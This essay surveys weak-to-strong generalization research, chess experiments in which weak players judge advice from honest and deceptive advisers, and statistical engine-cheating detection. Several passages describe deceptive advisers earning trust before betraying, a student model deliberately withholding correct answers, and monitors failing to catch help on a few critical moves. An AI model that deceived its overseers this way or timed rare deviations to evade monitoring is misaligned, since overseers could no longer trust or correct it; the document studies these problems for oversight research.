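Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 answers and mislabels 200 of them at random. The rule "approve right answers" agrees with the other 800 labels, and no other simple rule does better. A student that can recognise right answers will probably learn this rule and make no mistakes.

Now suppose the supervisor approves every long answer, including 200 wrong ones, and labels all the other answers correctly. The rule "approve right answers" still agrees with 800 labels, but "approve answers that are right or long" agrees with all 1,000. A student trained long enough will learn the second rule and repeat the supervisor's 200 mistakes. A million more labels from this supervisor wouldn't help, because they would all fit that rule too.

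Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes came from a supervisor that used some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce those mistakes exactly and gained little accuracy over its labels. When the researchers mixed the two kinds, the student removed the random mistakes and kept the others.

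Subtly bad recommendations cause systematic mistakes because they reliably look good to the supervisor. A student model trained on a doctor's labels might avoid the mistakes the doctor makes when tired but repeat those the doctor would make on any day. The student can still avoid a systematic mistake if that mistake is harder to learn than the truth. This may have happened on the language tasks, where larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

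### Unfamiliar material

Supervisors are especially likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a weak image classifier trained on ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs that had one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the stronger student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

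Jeon and colleagues' remedy uses several weak supervisors. The student starts with examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. Compared with the best alternative method, this improved results by 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on preferences. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no information about their accuracy. But if all the supervisors make the same mistake, the student will start by learning it.

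### Choosing which labels to use

Another remedy is to ignore labels that the student doesn't need. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a student to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. If the student probably knows the answer, it learns from its own. Otherwise it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

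The same student, Qwen-14B, learned from either a very weak supervisor (GPT-2) or a stronger one (Qwen-1.8B). The last three columns show the performance gap recovered.

| Task | Supervisor (accuracy) | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-2 (65%) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| Science questions | Qwen-1.8B (84%) | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | GPT-2 (65%) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
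| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Qwen-1.8B (79%) | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Everyday situations | GPT-2 (67%) | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Everyday situations | Qwen-1.8B (79%) | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The selective method did best in every row, but it recovered a smaller share of the wider gap on all three tasks. The students supervised by GPT-2 were also 7 to 15 percentage points less accurate than those with the stronger supervisor. Plain training recovered a much smaller share of the wider gap only on the questions about a passage. On those questions, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2, so it doesn't reliably help even when the gap is wide. The two supervisors came from different model families, which may account for some of these differences.

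In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) came much closer to the results of training on true labels. They trained a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, whether each of its labels was correct. The student then learned only from the labels this network rated most likely to be correct. The table gives accuracy for the largest students they tested on each task.

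| Task | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles (Qwen models) | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles (OLMo models) | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training rather than from the supervisor's. On general knowledge, the student was already so much more accurate than its supervisor that it would have scored 78% on Burns and colleagues' formula before seeing any labels. A high performance gap recovered may therefore be a poor measure of how much the supervision helped.

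In chess, the Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with true ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, the student did almost as well, at 43.6%. Many of the trusted moves that the dataset counted as wrong were also stronger than the official solutions, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

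The gains also grew when each student supervised the next. A chain of Qwen models that started with the weakest supervisor reached 48.2% on the puzzles, compared with 44.1% in a single step. But the OLMo results show that even a filtered supervisor can leave a large gap.

The filter has to learn from true labels. These came from other datasets for general knowledge and mathematics, and from other puzzles in the same collection for chess. The filter worked on new questions in the same format but was less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It was also less reliable on harder mathematics, where only 69% of the labels it selected were correct, compared with 98% in general knowledge and 95% in chess. To use it on superhuman advice, people would have to grade the weak model on questions they can answer and hope that the signs of a correct label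 are the same on questions they can't.

People could instead train the student only on easy cases they can label correctly. Burns and colleagues trained students on the correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The students improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Had the student already seen the answers?

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because the student had probably read human-level answers to similar questions during its initial training. Its training data also included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher. A weak supervisor may easily bring out an ability that people have often demonstrated in text, but no person can have demonstrated a superhuman ability.

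They reply with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. The students used DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. Trained on AlexNet's labels, one student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42% of its gap.

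The students had therefore never seen anyone do the task, but the categories, such as kinds of animals, were chosen by people, who can recognise them. The experiment shows that a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge that nobody taught the student directly, but not that it can bring out knowledge that no person has.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots of language models saved during their initial training in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Early snapshots didn't surpass their supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. This fits the objection, since later snapshots had been trained on more answers, but it also fits the view that initial training gives a model the concepts it needs to work answers out. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, the student improves and then levels off at a limit set by the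 supervisor's bias, so good initial training doesn't remove systematic errors.

### Are human errors easier to copy?

Language models learn from human writing, so a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what people think, including what they get wrong. The student models in these experiments had no comparable training on small models' mistakes. They may have failed to copy those mistakes because the mistakes were hard to predict. If so, human supervisors would get worse results.

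Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to each question, so the student could match every label by copying the verdict. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

In practice, the question won't include the supervisor's verdict, but a model that can predict human judgement well has much the same information. In the method's defence, the confidence loss still helped on several tasks even in this test. This objection nonetheless seems the more serious of the two, because the available evidence mostly supports it. The researchers suggest testing the method on real human errors by having schoolchildren label data for the strongest models.

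### Checking what the student has learned

Burns and colleagues graded their student models against true answers many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks for a final test. Developers who train a model to judge superhuman advice can't grade it against true answers and can only see how often it disagrees with its supervisor.

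Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One student disagrees with it on 28 questions, correcting 20 of its mistakes and getting wrong 8 questions it had right, so the student is right on 72. Another student also disagrees on 28 questions but corrects 8 mistakes and gets wrong 20 questions the supervisor had right, so it is right on 48. The supervisor can't tell from its own labels which student is better, because both disagree with those labels equally often.

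Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether a student's answers are consistent with each other. This would expose some failures, but a student that has learned to predict what a particular person would say may be as consistent as that person. Burns and colleagues also assume that the student has no goals that would lead it to withhold correct answers. The method is therefore aimed at a supervisor's honest mistakes and offers no clear protection against a student that deliberately gives wrong answers.

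If the two students kept up these rates over many questions, someone who could reliably settle 13 randomly chosen disagreements would identify the better student about 95% of the time. But that person would have to recognise when the supervisor is wrong, and the disagreements people can settle may be quite unlike those they can't.

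## Experiments with chess players: judging advice and spotting engine help

A chess engine can usually tell within seconds which of two moves is better. Researchers can therefore ask a weak evaluator to judge chess advice, hide the engine's assessment, and grade the judgment afterwards. Elo ratings also let them measure the capability gap. *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) gives 2882 as the highest human rating (Magnus Carlsen, in 2014) and an estimate of over 3600 for the engine Stockfish 16. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in 100 games against Stockfish 16, and a club player rated 1500 would score about one point in 180,000 games. These figures are rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing other engines.

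Engines grade positions in pawns. An evaluation of +2 means that White's advantage is worth about two pawns. Nobody has solved chess, so these evaluations aren't strictly ground truth, but *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats engines as accurate enough to measure the mistakes of much weaker players. For endings with six pieces or fewer, databases contain perfect play.

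A chess engine's evaluation comes without reasons. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tries to supply reasons by looking for ideas that hold after the engine's move but not after an alternative. It tests whether these ideas separate good positions from bad ones in new lines of play, so an explanation can pass without matching how the engine chose the move.

Engines also grade moves on the assumption that both sides will play strongly afterwards. Miller and colleagues point out that two positions can both be drawn with perfect play even though people find one easy to hold and the other very hard. The engine's top-ranked move may therefore be poor advice for a club player who won't find the necessary follow-up moves.

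### Advisers trained to help or deceive

Miller and colleagues proposed training chess programs as friendly and hostile advisers. Their design has four programs: the two advisers, a weaker player that receives the advice, and an opponent. Before every move, the adviser sends a message, which might be one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Over millions of games, the advisers would get better at helping or deceiving, and the player would get better at handling them. The opponent would train separately so that it couldn't learn to exploit the advisers' presence. People could take over the player's role later.

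The researchers most wanted to find how low the chance of a friendly adviser could fall before the player ignored all advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. A player in a hopeless position has little to lose and should listen to almost anybody, so the researchers would also have to track how well the player thought the game was going.

They also ask when a friendly adviser can prove that it is friendly. Suppose a player may open two of many doors, and the adviser suggests one before each choice. One door hides 100 points, another hides 10, and the rest hide nothing. A hostile adviser would never suggest the 100-point door, because the trust it gained would only let it keep the player from the other 10 points. A player who finds 100 points behind the first suggested door can therefore trust the second suggestion.

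If the game also has a trap that loses the player 1,000 points when opened second, a hostile adviser will give away 100 points to earn the trust it needs to cause that loss. A good first suggestion is then no longer evidence that the adviser can be trusted. Chess is closer to this second game, since one blunder can undo twenty good moves. But if a hostile chess adviser gives too many good moves, the player may win before the adviser suggests a bad one.

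### Two games of Deception Chess

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which three human volunteers advised a player called Alex against Komodo 12, a computer opponent. Zane puts Alex's rating very roughly at 800 to 900 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. They discussed the moves with him in an online chat for about two and a half hours. Zane was honest, while the other two advisers, Aphyer and Adam, wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew he was being deceived but not by whom.

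At move 17, Adam suggested a pawn advance that turned out to be White's first big mistake. Zane overlooked Black's best reply, so Alex heard no strong objection. At move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. Aphyer privately thought it was the best move too, but made up an objection, telling Alex that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting, so Alex chose a quieter move. When they checked the game with an engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped and that Zane's move would have been a serious mistake.

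Alex won, although he put 70% on Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, being the honest one, when a blind guess would have given each adviser one chance in three. His mistake didn't stop him from winning because he concentrated on the moves. He asked whether each suggestion would leave him better off than the alternatives, and he avoided positions that looked risky. In *Deception Chess*, he says he recognised many good moves that he would never have considered himself, and found judging moves much easier than finding them. This is direct testimony for verification asymmetry, though only from one player about one game.

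Alex also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. This rule is sound if at least one adviser is honest, because any move they all recommend has the honest adviser's support. It doesn't protect the player from that adviser's own mistakes, and move 17 was nearly such a case. Deceptive advisers can also prevent agreement on good moves by objecting to them.

Alex's caution also led him to reject some good advice. Late in the game, Zane suggested a sacrifice that he believed led to a won ending, but it looked suspicious to Alex, who played something else. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back moves like this and suggest ones that are easier to trust. That might win more games, but it would be less than fully honest with the player.

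The win itself is weak evidence. Zane estimates Komodo's real strength at 1200 to 1300, and a player rated 400 points lower would normally score about 9% against it, so the advice probably helped. But Komodo gave away material in the opening and played badly after move 25, and nobody measured how Alex would have done alone. The deceivers also mostly recommended good moves. Aphyer planned to build trust and betray Alex later, and thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. The gap between Alex and his advisers was about 700 points, compared with roughly 2,000 between a club player and a modern engine.

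Max, the player in the second game, was new to chess and lost. His three advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, which uses a different rating scale. Max sometimes misread the notation and played moves that nobody had suggested. At move 22, Blake, a deceptive adviser, told him to capture a rook. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and took the rook, and the computer took his queen.

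Afterwards, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He was right to distrust Blake, at least by the end, but he lost by following Blake's advice. Alex trusted the wrong adviser and still won. Max's mistake was easy to check, since White's queen was already attacking his, but verification asymmetry didn't help him because he was a beginner with no time to use it.

Conor also found it hard to justify good moves to Max, because they could discuss only a move or two ahead and otherwise had to rely on general principles, which the deceivers could quote just as well. Good advice may become harder to justify in this way as the capability gap grows. But Zane organised only two games, and the player, the advisers and the opponent all differed between them, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

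### What a player can check in an argument

Zane's games prompted Richard Willis to post two chess positions in *AI debate* (2023). Willis wrote the arguments for both sides, posing as pairs of AI systems, and invited readers to decide which move to play. In the first position, three of the five readers who gave a verdict preferred the weaker move, including the strongest of them, rated 2100. The two moves were close in quality, so this result is only weak evidence about whether readers can tell good advice from bad.

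The readers' reasons are more informative. One reader, rated about 1450, first sided with the honest argument but gave up on it because its main line was too long to follow. The reader suspected that the line overlooked a chance for White to capture an undefended knight, but that capture would have let Black force checkmate in two moves. Another reader picked the right move partly by guessing that Willis had found it with a computer, because it looked less natural than the alternative. A deceptive adviser could easily exploit that reasoning by recommending a bad move that looks unnatural.

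In the second position, readers could question both sides. The honest side argued that White should defend a pawn by moving another pawn one square, which an engine evaluated at +2. The deceptive side argued that White should move the same pawn two squares, which the engine evaluated at −2. One reader questioned both sides at length and chose the losing move with 75% confidence.

The deceptive argument depended on a forcing sequence. If Black responded by capturing a pawn, White could give three checks and come out with a rook for a knight and a pawn, which is normally a good trade. The reader could verify this by moving the pieces and counting what was left, but White was losing in the resulting position. Even after seeing the engine's evaluation and looking six moves ahead, the reader couldn't see why.

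The honest side had already given a hint when the reader asked about a different first move. It mentioned that a very similar sequence would win material but leave Black slightly better, because the position was blocked, Black's knight would be very strong and White's rooks would struggle. To check this, the reader would have had to judge how much a knight is worth in that kind of position, which is much of what separates strong players from weaker ones. A tactical flaw is easier for a weak player to check because it ends in something they can see, such as checkmate or a lost rook, rather than in a positional assessment they can't make.

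The set-up also helped the deceiver. The two sides could only answer the reader's questions, not respond to each other, so the honest side never had a chance to attack the losing move. Willis thought the reader could have revealed the disagreement by asking the honest side about that move, but would still have had to decide whom to believe.

### Advice without reasons

Tournament players do little better when they get an adviser's verdict without any argument. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon to judge whether White or Black had a slight or a large advantage in each of 20 positions. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser had a rating of 2335, higher than any participant's, and was right on 75% of the positions. The other was an unrated casual player who was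 right on 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some participants knew which adviser they had, and the others knew only that each was equally likely.

| Participants | Before advice | After weak adviser | After strong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.8% | 38.4% | 50.8% |
| Lower-rated half | 31.2% | 26.1% | 42.5% |

Participants left about three-quarters of their answers unchanged. When they disagreed with an adviser they knew to be strong, the lower-rated half adopted the adviser's answer 39% of the time and the higher-rated half 43%. When they knew the adviser was weak, these figures dropped to 14% and 10%. Participants gave some weight to the adviser's strength, but they would have scored 75% by copying the strong adviser every time.

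Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that participants could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know which adviser they had. An adviser picked at random was right 45% of the time, so most participants would have done better by always copying the advice than by using their own judgement. But the lower-rated half adopted the unknown adviser's answer in only 27% of disagreements, and the higher-rated half in 15%.

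This task had almost no verification asymmetry, because the advice was an evaluation of a position and the only way to check it was to evaluate the position again. Players had four minutes to do this for ten positions. Even among strong players, accuracy in evaluating positions depends on skill. In Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues' *Intuition in chess* (2023), 63 players ranging from candidate masters to world-class evaluated positions, and differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. They judged simple positions more accurately than complex ones. A player who compares two recommended moves by asking which leads to a better position, as Alex did, relies on the same skill.

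### Spotting engine help by eye

Chess players also judge superhuman moves when they suspect an opponent of cheating with an engine. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, and Jordan von Hippel tested how well players do this in an online tournament, in which eight players rated from about 1700 to 2300 played 56 games. Before some games, the researchers secretly told a player that he or she would receive engine moves at critical moments and could choose whether to use them.

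In von Hippel's *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, players could accuse any of their opponents after the tournament. They gained one point for each correct accusation and lost one for each false one, while cheaters lost 1.5 points for each correct accusation against them. The prize money depended on these points as well as on the games, so players had reason to cheat discreetly and accuse carefully.

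Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the accusations were correct. Smerdon compares this with 50% for guessing, which is the right baseline only if half of all opponents were cheating. The figure also leaves out the cheaters whom nobody accused. Players could choose which games to complain about, so the 69% describes their most confident suspicions.

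The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent had played nor the gap between the players' ratings affected suspicion. Smerdon suspects that people blame their opponent to avoid blaming themselves. An opponent may also look unusually precise when there are many blunders to punish.

Smerdon and von Hippel then used 72 records from the tournament, each showing a game from one player's side, for an online test with a balance of cheating and clean play. Each participant saw seven games and judged whether each involved cheating. They could see the players' approximate ratings, the time spent on each move and the engine's evaluation throughout the game, and could also run their own engines. More than 4,000 people with verified ratings took part, and on average they were right about 54% of the time. Those with over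 ten years' experience reached 58%. Stronger players did better than weaker ones, but experience mattered more.

If participants had no bias toward accusing or acquitting, 54% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2. The judge in the earlier example, who caught 60% of bad recommendations and rejected 20% of good ones, had a d′ of 1.1. Individual scores on a seven-game test mean very little. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three right. Forty-five people got all seven right, but if 4,000 people each had a 54% chance of being right on each game, about 54 of them would get all seven by luck.

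Smerdon gave these results in a podcast interview, *This Grandmaster Ran The World's Largest Chess Cheating Experiment* (2024). He and von Hippel don't appear to have published them in a journal, and the interview figures don't separate missed cheaters from false accusations. All the answers were about the same 72 records, and the cheaters in them received only occasional help.

People are much better at spotting an engine when it plays every move. In Eisma and colleagues' experiment, 24 players each played eight fast games and had to decide whether their opponent was a human or an engine. Every opponent took ten seconds per move, so players couldn't use speed to tell them apart. The opponents were a human, Stockfish at full strength, a weakened Stockfish, and Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person. Each type of opponent played 48 games.

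| Opponent | Judged to be an engine | Judged to be human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 |
| Maia | 15 | 33 |
| Stockfish, weakened | 30 | 18 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 36 | 12 |

Players recognised full-strength Stockfish in 75% of games and mistook the human for an engine in 29%, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. But the human opponent was weaker than most of the participants, so players may have assumed that anyone who beat them easily was a machine. They judged Maia to be human almost exactly as often as they did the real human. Stronger players tended to be better at recognising Stockfish and worse at recognising Maia, although with only 24 players neither tendency was statistically significant. Expertise may help people notice moves that don't look human, but not help them recognise a machine that has learned to play like one.

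People's suspicions can also depend on what they know about the situation. In *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez had 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500 play short matches, some with engine help and some without. Players tended to become suspicious when a move looked awkward, the quality of play varied or the opponent used time erratically. But only one of the unaided players suspected an opponent of using an engine. Players who had an engine themselves were more suspicious, apparently because they assumed everyone was playing under the same conditions.

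### Too good or slightly bad

A trusted engine would solve the problem of bad chess advice but not that of catching cheaters. Smerdon's participants could see how good every move was, but they had to work out whether a human could have found it, which an evaluation doesn't show. Willis's reader needed only an evaluation, and a few seconds with an engine would have shown it falling to −2. The 54% result is therefore weak evidence of how well people can judge the quality of a move.

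A move that no human would normally play is some evidence of engine help, but its strangeness can mislead a player who is judging advice. A superhuman adviser's good moves often look strange, so a player who rejected every strange move would lose much of the best advice.

Someone looking for a cheat can study all the moves together after the game, while a player has to accept or reject each piece of advice before seeing what it leads to. But the player can examine the adviser's reasons and ask for more.

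Both tasks are hard when only a few moves matter. Max lost his queen because of a single bad recommendation. Occasional engine help may benefit a cheater less than it seems to, since the cheaters in Smerdon's tournament played worse than usual on the moves they chose without help. But *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) reports that even a statistical monitor based only on move quality has great difficulty catching a player who gets help on only a handful of moves per game.

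## Statistical cheating detection in organised chess

Players who judged single games by eye did little better than chance in Smerdon and von Hippel's online test, so tournament officials need better evidence than an opponent's impression. They compare a player's moves with an engine's over several games and work out how often an honest player of the same strength would match the engine that closely.

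Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master (the title below grandmaster), designed the best-known statistical method for detecting cheating in chess. He explains it to tournament officials in *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (2025). The International Chess Federation, FIDE, recognises a two-stage procedure, with a quick screening and a slower full test, but its regulations don't require Regan's formulas.

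### Screening

Regan compares matching the engine to tossing a coin. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 50 heads on average. Similarly, a player rated about 2100 can expect to choose Stockfish's preferred move on about 50 of 100 moves. A z-score is the distance between a result and its expected value, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much results vary by chance):

z = (actual matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation.

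For 100 coin tosses, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. A player rated 2100 who matches the engine on 65 moves therefore has a z-score of (65 − 50) ÷ 5, or 3. Totals like these closely follow a bell curve, on which an honest player would do at least this well about once in 750 attempts. High scores quickly become rarer, as figures from Regan's lecture slides, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), show:

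| z-score | How often an honest player would do at least this well |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The screening puts players of every rating on the same scale, with 50 as the expected score and 5 as the standard deviation. It also takes into account how much weaker a player's moves were than the engine's choices when the two differed. By default it covers turns 9 to 60, which leaves out opening moves that many players know by heart. Officials can have the scores within an hour of the games finishing.

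The rate at which a player's moves match the engine's depends little on strength. The expected rate is 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800, partly because about a fifth of positions have an obvious best move. If a player rated 2100 played like a world champion for 100 moves, or about four games, they would typically match the engine 61 times instead of the expected 50, for a z-score of only 2.2. Over 400 moves, the expected number of matches is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so 244 matches would give a z-score of 4.4. Four times as many moves only doubles the z-score, so detecting even a large difference in skill takes many moves.

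Screening can also protect players from weak accusations. An engine's top move often changes during the first moments of its search, and an accuser may count a match if the suspect's move was the top move at any point. An accuser may also pick the stretch of a game that matches best. The screening runs the engine for a fixed time and uses whole games. Regan thinks officials can dismiss a complaint if the score is below 60, unless they have more specific evidence. The screening report also covers the opponents' moves, and after a series of surprising wins it often shows that the opponents played badly.

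### The full test

Screening compares a player with a broad average, but the number of obvious moves varies widely between games. The full test estimates what a player of a given strength would do in each position that arose. This takes hours of computing per game.

For each position, the model turns the engine's evaluations into a probability for every legal move. In his slides, Regan compares the player's choice to rolling a 1,000-sided die, on which a move with a 30% probability gets 300 sides. The probabilities depend on a few numbers that describe the player's skill, including how well the player senses small differences between moves and how reliably they avoid tactical disasters. Regan fitted these numbers to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 at each rating level.

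If r is the probability that the player plays the engine's top move in a position, the expected number of matching moves is the sum of r over all positions. *Chess Signatures of Play* gives the standard deviation as the square root of the sum of r × (1 − r).

Suppose the player with 65 matches had an easy set of positions. A player rated 2100 would find the top move 90% of the time in 40 of them and 40% of the time in the other 60. The expected number of matches is then 36 + 24, or 60, and the standard deviation is about 4.2. The z-score falls from 3 to about 1.2, which an honest player would reach about one time in eight. According to Regan, the most common outcome of a full test is that the player faced clearer choices than usual and the score drops, often into the normal range.

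Only the full test is meant to support a judgement. Regan reports screening scores on a 0–100 scale partly to stop officials from treating them as verdicts. In the full test, he lowers z-scores by 10–15% because moves in the same game aren't fully independent.

Regan checked the model on millions of randomised trials to make sure that honest play doesn't produce more high scores than it should. He calls a model "safe" if it passes this check, but points out that such a model can still miss cheats. He has accepted a less sensitive test in return for a test he can explain, which matters if a player's career may depend on the result.

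### The same score in different settings

Regan estimates that official prize events produce nearly 100,000 results a year. If all of them were honest, about 130 would still reach 65 matches in 100 or the equivalent. Such a score might alarm an official at one small tournament, but many similar tournaments take place elsewhere on the same weekend. At an event as large as the Chess Olympiad, Regan would expect one or two such scores.

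Scores can be more extreme than that without looking like successful cheating. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who won only four points from nine games. Under the bell curve, an honest player would get a score that high about once in 35 years of such events, so it may be unwise to treat a screening score as an exact probability.

The meaning of a score also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates the rate at about 1 in 10,000 in person and 1 in 50 online. The table applies these rates to 100,000 results, using a threshold of a z-score of at least 3.

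| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 10 | 2,000 |
| Honest players who reach z = 3 | about 130 | about 130 |
| Chance that a player with this score is cheating, if every cheat reaches it | 7% | 94% |
| The same chance, if one cheat in ten reaches it | under 1% | about 60% |

A score that makes cheating likely online is therefore weak evidence of cheating in person. The last row shows that a high score is also weaker evidence if the test misses most cheats.

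Regan uses a shortcut for higher scores. An honest player reaches z = 4 about once in 30,000 attempts. Dividing 30,000 by 10,000 gives odds of only 3 to 1 that an in-person player with this score is cheating, while dividing by 50 gives 600 to 1 online. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals in many sports, requires "comfortable satisfaction", which Regan interprets as 99% to 99.9% certainty. By that standard, z = 4 may be enough online, but an in-person case with no other evidence needs about z = 5.

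This shortcut assumes that nearly every cheat would reach z = 4. If only one in ten did, the online odds would be 60 to 1. Regan argues that the odds would stay at 600 to 1, because a test that gives few cheats a high score would also give fewer honest players a high score. His argument holds only if honest players get high scores less often than the bell curve implies.

Evidence from outside the game can settle a case at a much lower score. One honest player in 161 would reach a z-score of 2.5, but if officials also find a phone on a player with that score, coincidence is a poor explanation because few honest players carry phones during games. But the evidence must be connected to cheating. Learning that a high scorer wore green trainers adds nothing, because officials who search long enough will find something unusual about anyone.

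### What Chess.com discloses

Online platforms can also record clicks and the timing of moves. If two kinds of evidence are independent and equally important, Regan adds their z-scores and divides by √2. Two scores of 3.5, neither of which is enough for an in-person case, combine to about 4.95. An honest player would reach that score about once in 2.7 million attempts.

Chess.com, a platform with over 250 million members, describes its detection system in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The system considers more than 100 factors and closes an account when together they indicate that the player's performance is extremely improbable. About 85% of closures happen without human review. Staff examine less clear cases, and a panel that includes strong players decides cases against titled players. In prize events, players must also use monitoring software, usually with two cameras, and this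 monitoring can provide evidence without anyone having to judge a move.

*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026), one of Chess.com's monthly updates, reports that the company closed 148,623 accounts in June 2026, including those of 18 titled players. In the first quarter of the year, according to *The Board Report* (2026), members played 2.6 billion games and the company closed about 412,000 accounts. These totals include closures for violations other than engine use, such as losing on purpose to get weaker opponents.

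Chess.com doesn't publish its formulas or thresholds because cheats could use them to avoid detection, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation that led to an account closure. A Harvard statistician reviewed the algorithms in 2016, and experts from the US chess federation reviewed the system in 2020. Chess.com has also shown it to well-known grandmasters, some of whom praise it on the company's page, but they had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

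Outsiders also can't measure how many honest players lose their accounts. Between January and March 2025, Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of those appeals, or roughly 56. The low success rate could mean that mistakes are very rare. It could also arise because the company decides the appeals itself and players struggle to rebut evidence they can't see. Most owners of closed accounts didn't appeal, perhaps because they were guilty or because opening another account was easier.

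Chess.com also says it has received hundreds of confessions, which is better evidence that many closures are correct. But several of the confessions it quotes include a request for reinstatement, and an innocent player might confess to get an account back.

The company accepts some false positives because, it says, a threshold strict enough to prevent almost all of them would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. It has so many users that even a very low error rate affects many people. *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports about 152,000 account closures in January, or 0.52% of active users, which implies about 29 million active users. If the system wrongly closed one in 10,000 honest accounts that month, about 2,900 innocent players lost their accounts, which is only about 2% of all closures.

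The closures also don't show how many cheats escape, because they include only the players the system caught. They therefore can't establish whether fewer than 1% of online players cheat, as Chess.com says, or between 1% and 2%, as Regan estimates.

### When help is rare

Suppose a player rated 2100 uses one engine move in each of four games. The player would have found some of these moves anyway, so the help adds at most four to the expected 50 matches with the engine's choices. This raises the z-score by at most 0.8, and chance alone often changes it by more.

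Yet help with a single move can substantially improve a player's results. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, simulated games between two copies of Stockfish, both set to play at a rating of 1500. A helper at the program's maximum rating of 3190 could replace a limited number of White's moves. Without help, White scored an average of 0.515 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. One well-chosen move raised this to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. By the Elo formula, these gains equal about 140 and 255 rating points.

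One engine move at a random point in the game made almost no difference, and five raised the average only to 0.585, so most of the benefit comes from a few critical positions.

Keren treats these scores as an upper bound for human players, who are more likely than the simulated players to waste a good position. He estimates about 0.63 for people with one assisted move. Even this may be too high if cheaters play worse on their own moves, as they did in Smerdon's tournament.

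In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson measured detection using artificial records rather than real games, and their own monitor rather than Regan's test. Each record covered 40 moves, with numbers for the difficulty of each position and the quality of each move. The monitor tracks how difficulty and quality vary together during a game.

The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each game, it multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how unusual the game was. A game more unusual than 99% of honest ones multiplies the total by about 4.5, while an average game multiplies it by about 0.64. The monitor raises an alarm if the total reaches 100. The factors average less than 1 for honest play, which guarantees that an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many games the monitor checks. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of that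 player's honest games. With the usual tests, repeated testing of an honest player will eventually produce an alarm.

The table shows average scores from Keren's simulation and detection rates for a 40-game match from Turk and Polson's.

| Assisted moves per game | Average score | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | at most 1% (false alarm) |
| 1 | 0.705 | near 0% |
| 2 | 0.822 | near 0% |
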